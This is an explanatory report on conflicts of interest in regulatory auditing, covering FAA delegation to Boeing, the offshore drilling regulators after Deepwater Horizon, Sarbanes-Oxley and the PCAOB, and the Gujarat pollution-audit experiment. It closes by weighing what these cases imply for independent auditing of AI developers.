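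Alternating weeks was a sensible way to run the comparison, since the planes came from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing knew about the trial, and officials can learn about common defects from a few months of data, but not rare ones. If Boeing certified 150 planes during the trial and missed a disastrous defect on an average of one plane in every 1,000, there would be an 86% chance that it missed none on those 150 (0.999^150). The comparison also cannot reveal a defect that both sets of inspectors overlook, as the FAA had overlooked the missing bolts.

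The FAA has a better argument for handing the job back, which is that its inspectors can spend more time on earlier stages of production. This depends on the agency sending them there. The job it returned is also limited to checking that a plane matches an approved design. With MCAS, the FAA went wrong in deciding whether the design itself was safe.

### The Minerals Management Service

The FAA did not depend on aircraft sales for money, but the Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected billions of dollars a year in rents and royalties from the oil companies it regulated. Created within the Interior Department in 1982, MMS leased areas of seabed to these companies and enforced safety rules on their rigs. More drilling brought in more money, and strict inspections could delay drilling. This conflict mattered even without bribery, because presidents and members of Congress judged the agency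 partly by how much oil and revenue it produced.

The safety side of the agency was small. An Interior Department review in 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency also adopted many standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which also represented the oil industry in Washington. Since the 1990s, MMS had considered requiring companies to have safety management systems, but the companies argued that their voluntary programmes were enough.

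On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up a BP well in the Gulf and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled the well. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Workers had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to interpret it. When BP asked to change its procedure for closing the well temporarily, an official at the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), approved the request in about 90 minutes.

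A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate at MMS, and that its staff lacked the training and resources to oversee deepwater drilling. FAA engineers might have objected to MCAS if they had known more about it. MMS had a more basic problem. Its officials had no standard to compare BP's records with, so even a complete set would have been of limited use to them.

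### Splitting the agency

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS in May 2010. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. A year later, he divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled inspections and enforcement. Salazar ordered the break-up before the commission reported, although NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental group, credits the split to the commission. The commission wanted to go further by giving the safety agency more independence and a director with a fixed term.

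The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has questioned whether the conflict over revenue caused the disaster. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), he notes that the staff who collected revenue worked mostly in Colorado and had little to do with those who regulated rigs in the Gulf. He gives more weight to politicians of both parties who wanted more offshore production. In his view, separating the offices would not make a future president or Congress more patient with a cautious regulator, and it could make coordination harder.

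In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that BSEE's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. The agency was still relying on some policies from before Deepwater Horizon. The split may still have been right, but these findings suggest that an agency with a clear safety mission also needs the people and procedures to carry it out.

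### Safety management on the rigs

The second reform changed how the companies themselves managed safety. From November 2011, offshore operators had to run a Safety and Environmental Management System. Each had to identify the hazards at its facilities, write safe procedures, train workers, assess changes before making them and investigate accidents. BSEE added requirements in 2013, including a right for any worker to stop a dangerous job and audits by accredited outsiders, whom the operator chose and paid.

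This approach relies on companies' knowledge because each deepwater well has its own geology and equipment, and officials cannot write a detailed rule for every decision a crew might face. A company that has to look for its own hazards may find some that no regulator would have thought of. But it may also produce well-organised documents that have little effect on the crew.

In 2012 a committee of the National Academies warned BSEE not to treat the systems as a checklist, since an inspector can confirm that a manual exists without learning whether anybody uses it. The committee wanted inspectors to talk to workers and observe what they did. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the blowout, was more critical in 2016. It objected that the rules required companies to carry out certain activities but not to reduce risk to any particular level. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's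 voluntary programme, had the same weakness.

Researchers cannot easily measure how many accidents the requirement has prevented, because disasters are rare and the reform covered every operator, as with nuclear power after Three Mile Island. The government also introduced stricter rules on well design, and the amount of drilling rose and fell with the price of oil.

### The merger of 2026

The division between leasing and safety lasted less than fifteen years. The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would merge BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order in July. The new agency will handle leases, permits, inspections and environmental oversight together, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore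 Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*.

The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the merger will reduce duplicated work and make decisions more consistent, and cites more than a decade of experience with separate bureaus. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Streamline Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul* (2026) notes that the department has promised to keep all existing regulatory protections. The energy lawyer Jim Noe told E&E News that people had discussed reuniting the bureaus ever since the split and that pressure from the oil industry did not drive the decision. His account is plausible, since separating the bureaus added coordination work. Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), which relays his comments, comes from his own law firm.

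Senior Democrats asked GAO on 8 July to investigate whether the merger could undermine the stronger oversight introduced after 2010 (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Few others in Congress seemed alarmed. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026), an earlier article, describes a mixed response in April and reports that some lawmakers appeared not to know about the plan.

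The merger only partly recreates MMS. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, reunites the two bureaus but keeps revenue collection under separate management from safety. Leasing still creates a similar conflict on a smaller scale, since officials responsible for expanding production will again share a director with those who can stop it. It is too early to know whether inspectors will become less strict.

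Burgum could reverse this reform by order because Salazar had made it by order, and Congress never wrote the separation of leasing and safety into law. Congress did write the limits on delegation to aircraft manufacturers into law, so the FAA cannot cancel them, though it can return work to Boeing within them.

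## Who pays the auditor in company accounts and factory pollution

Boeing paid the employees who certified its planes on the FAA's behalf. In most industries, a company also chooses and pays its outside auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress changed who hires a listed company's auditor and who inspects the auditor's work. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat went further in 2009 and stopped factories from choosing or paying their own auditors.

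### The conflict of interest

An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients. A client can influence the audit without bribes or threats by asking several auditors how they would treat a doubtful item and hiring the one whose answer it likes best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. An honest report could lose the auditor $10 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make honesty more profitable. If the chance were 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough. A reformer can therefore reduce the income an auditor risks by being honest, raise the chance of discovery or increase the penalty.

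Some psychologists doubt that incentives are the whole problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite work suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods would not easily explain this pattern.

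### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved those accounts year after year. Enron corrected several years of accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December.

Andersen also worked for Enron as a consultant. Enron paid it $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They see two separate problems: Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and it rewarded its staff for keeping clients happy.

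The $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron, but the Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. In February 2001, senior Andersen staff discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from the account in March.

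Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The risk of such a severe penalty had not kept Andersen honest. Its collapse also left large companies with only four big audit firms to choose from, which gives officials a reason to hesitate before ruining another.

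A second scandal emerged at WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited. Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit there, found that managers had disguised ordinary costs as investments. The finance chief asked her to postpone her review, but she took the matter to the head of the board's audit committee, and in June 2002 WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false entries. The case supports Schuett's argument that internal auditors at AI developers should be able to go directly to the board.

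### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, after Congress passed it almost unanimously. The Act changed both the companies and the institutions that check them.

| Change | Who has to act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Chief executive and finance chief | Sign the accounts and vouch for the controls behind them; a wilfully false signature can mean prison |
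| Internal controls, such as having two people approve a payment | Managers, and the auditor at larger companies | Report every year on whether the controls work |
| Audit committee | Independent directors | Hire, pay and oversee the auditor; receive complaints from staff |
| Limits on other services | Auditor | Stop keeping an audit client's books, designing its accounting systems or running its internal audit |
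| Rotation | Auditor | Replace the partner in charge after five years, though the firm can stay |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | A new nonprofit body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Register auditors, set standards, inspect audits and impose fines |

The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Compulsory fees from listed companies and stockbrokers fund it, so nobody can withhold money in response to a harsh inspection.

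Auditors did not get that protection. The audit committee, not the managers whose figures they check, now hires them. This is a real improvement, but the company still pays them and the committee can still switch firms. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out. In 2013, after considering this reform, Duflo and colleagues knew of none anywhere that had fundamentally altered the incentives of outside auditors.

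### Costs, corrections and inspections

The reports on internal controls were the most expensive part of the Act. For companies whose auditors also had to check the controls, the average yearly cost fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the biggest risks, according to a 2009 SEC survey.

In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev estimated what companies got for this money. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance, so he compared companies just above and just below that line. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended. They also paid much higher audit fees, and on balance the requirement reduced the market value of small companies. The result is weak evidence about large companies, which can spread the cost over more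 revenue.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are harder to interpret because their number rises both when accounts get worse and when checking gets better. Restatements increased after the Act, peaked in 2006 and then fell by more than half within a few years. The rise probably came from auditors finding old errors, and better controls may then have prevented new ones. GAO reported in 2013 that companies exempt from the auditor's check of their controls generally restated more often than the others. But the exempt companies were smaller, and small companies tend to have weaker accounting departments anyway.

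The evidence on inspections is stronger because some auditors could not be inspected. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, but several governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with auditors whom the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. He found no such gap before inspections began, so older differences between the countries probably do not explain it.

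Inspections also drove auditors out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act, and that these firms were worse on average than those that stayed. Their exit is a benefit in an industry with plenty of replacements.

Nobody has worked out whether the Act as a whole was worth its cost. *SOX after Ten Years*, a research review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014), concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence tying the improvement to the Act was weak. The Act applied to nearly every listed company at once, so researchers have few unaffected companies to compare with the rest. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors still depend on their clients, and that the board's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking.

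### The oversight board in 2026

The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, it can also dismiss them without giving a reason. CFO Dive reports that the board's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down in July 2025. That year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept that provision out of the final version.

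The SEC instead replaced four of the PCAOB's five members early in 2026, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019, according to the PCAOB's announcement. Ernst & Young is one of the four big firms the board inspects. Logothetis knows how a large audit works, but his career also fits the pattern that people worried about regulatory capture look for. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said the new members would bring "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors".

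The board has less money too. Ho reports in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* that the outgoing members cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. They also cut pay for the chair by 52% and for other board members by 42%, which may make it harder to recruit people from audit firms.

One member wanted deeper cuts. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* argues that if a rising rate of deficient audits justified a bigger budget, two years of falling rates should justify a smaller one. But auditors may be doing better because they expect to be inspected, in which case cutting inspections could undo the gain. The rate also depends on which audits the inspectors pick.

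Logothetis wants to change how inspectors choose audits. In April he said they should use each audit firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and risky parts of the accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He thinks this might let the board inspect more audits. The firms know their clients best, but their assessments will leave out risks they have missed and may leave out those they would prefer to hide. The FAA had the same difficulty with Boeing. The board could check for such omissions by choosing some audits at random and comparing what inspectors find there with what they find in audits chosen using the firms' assessments.

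### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered the dirtier ones to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they hadn't taken.

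Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

| Part of the new system | How it worked | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers allocated an auditor to each plant | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor |
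| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Plants rewarding a good result, or paying too little for real measurements |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, typically ten days later | Invented readings |
| Accuracy bonus, second year only | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest | Careless or dishonest work by auditors with a guaranteed fee |

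Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, which made them look legal but not suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80% but did not end them, since readings just below the particulate limit were still much more common in audit reports than in re-checks.

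Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported fewer pollution readings within the legal limit at plants in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors signing up. This result also counts against the more pessimistic psychologists, because the same firms reported more truthfully under the new incentives.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest fifth of readings. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings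 were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Moderately dirty plants had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported honestly, because the regulator rarely penalized them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was only slightly above.

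Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, on assumptions they call strong. They also warn that the results could fade if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of central payment, because all the treated plants got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor unless someone re-checked the readings. There are some hints that the other parts mattered. Reported pollution jumped at treated plants when the accuracy bonuses began, although no group went without the bonus for comparison. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently had a re-check. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that a common fund alone would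 make AI auditors honest.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed or pooled fees and re-checks in January 2015, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) later issued national rules that also assign environmental auditors at random, but leave fees to future guidelines. Another clause lets auditors accept work from the companies they audit, so it isn't clear how widely random assignment will apply.

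### When more inspections achieve little

The same four economists also tested whether the regulator could solve the problem by inspecting plants more often itself. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of the 960 plants in the sample got extra inspections. The trial paid for enough visits to bring these plants up to the legal minimum, but the regulator had to allocate the extra visits at random.

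The 2014 version of the study, by Duflo and colleagues, reports that treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But officials did not catch more of the extreme polluters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the final version by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that compliance had risen only slightly.

The regulator saved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters, and it already had a fair idea which plants those were. When it chose where to inspect, it visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. On that estimate, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would increase the total reduction in pollution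 by only about a third.

This is an argument for letting inspectors use their judgement, which is often restricted by rules against favouritism. But the regulator still had poor information about pollution, and the economists expect better monitoring to reduce emissions. More accurate audits could supply some of the missing information. An inspector who knows which plant is polluting at eleven times the limit can visit it first and threaten the owner with a credible penalty.

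### What carries over to AI auditors

Most current plans for AI auditing keep the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. Connecticut's pilot, for example, may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to AI Frontiers. Companies could then shop around among them.

Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money for audits: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, or a levy on all developers. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. A levy could be small. At 0.5% of revenue, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would contribute $25 million a year, about what a year of computing would cost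 at the rate METR used it during its August investigation.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies tend to do more of it where risks are severe, information is secret and a few firms dominate. They therefore recommend that government staff take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to an AI model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision. The comparison describes what industries do and does not measure which arrangements work best, so it is a weaker guide than an experiment.

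The small number of developers would make the Gujarat system harder to copy. The experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, and their skills were broadly interchangeable. AI evaluators specialise, so a random draw could assign experts on biological weapons to test for deception. An official could assign evaluators instead, or draw at random within each speciality. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments would suit AI. Researchers would also struggle to test any such system. If they divided six developers into two groups of three, all three treated companies would do better than the other three by chance one time in 20, and no result could be stronger than that.

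Secrecy makes re-checks harder for AI than for factory pollution. An engineer can take a water sample at a factory's outlet, but a second team of AI evaluators would need the developer's internal records and perhaps the model itself. Every extra team increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or using AI tools to summarise it.

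The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to transfer. The particulate limit in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could compare their readings. AI evaluators have no agreed definition of a dangerous capability, and they use different tests and scoring methods. If two teams used the same flawed test, as with Volkswagen's emissions tests, they would agree and both collect the bonus. But AI tests are easier to repeat, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team, while a factory's waste changes from day to day. A bonus could therefore start with questions that have checkable answers, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack.
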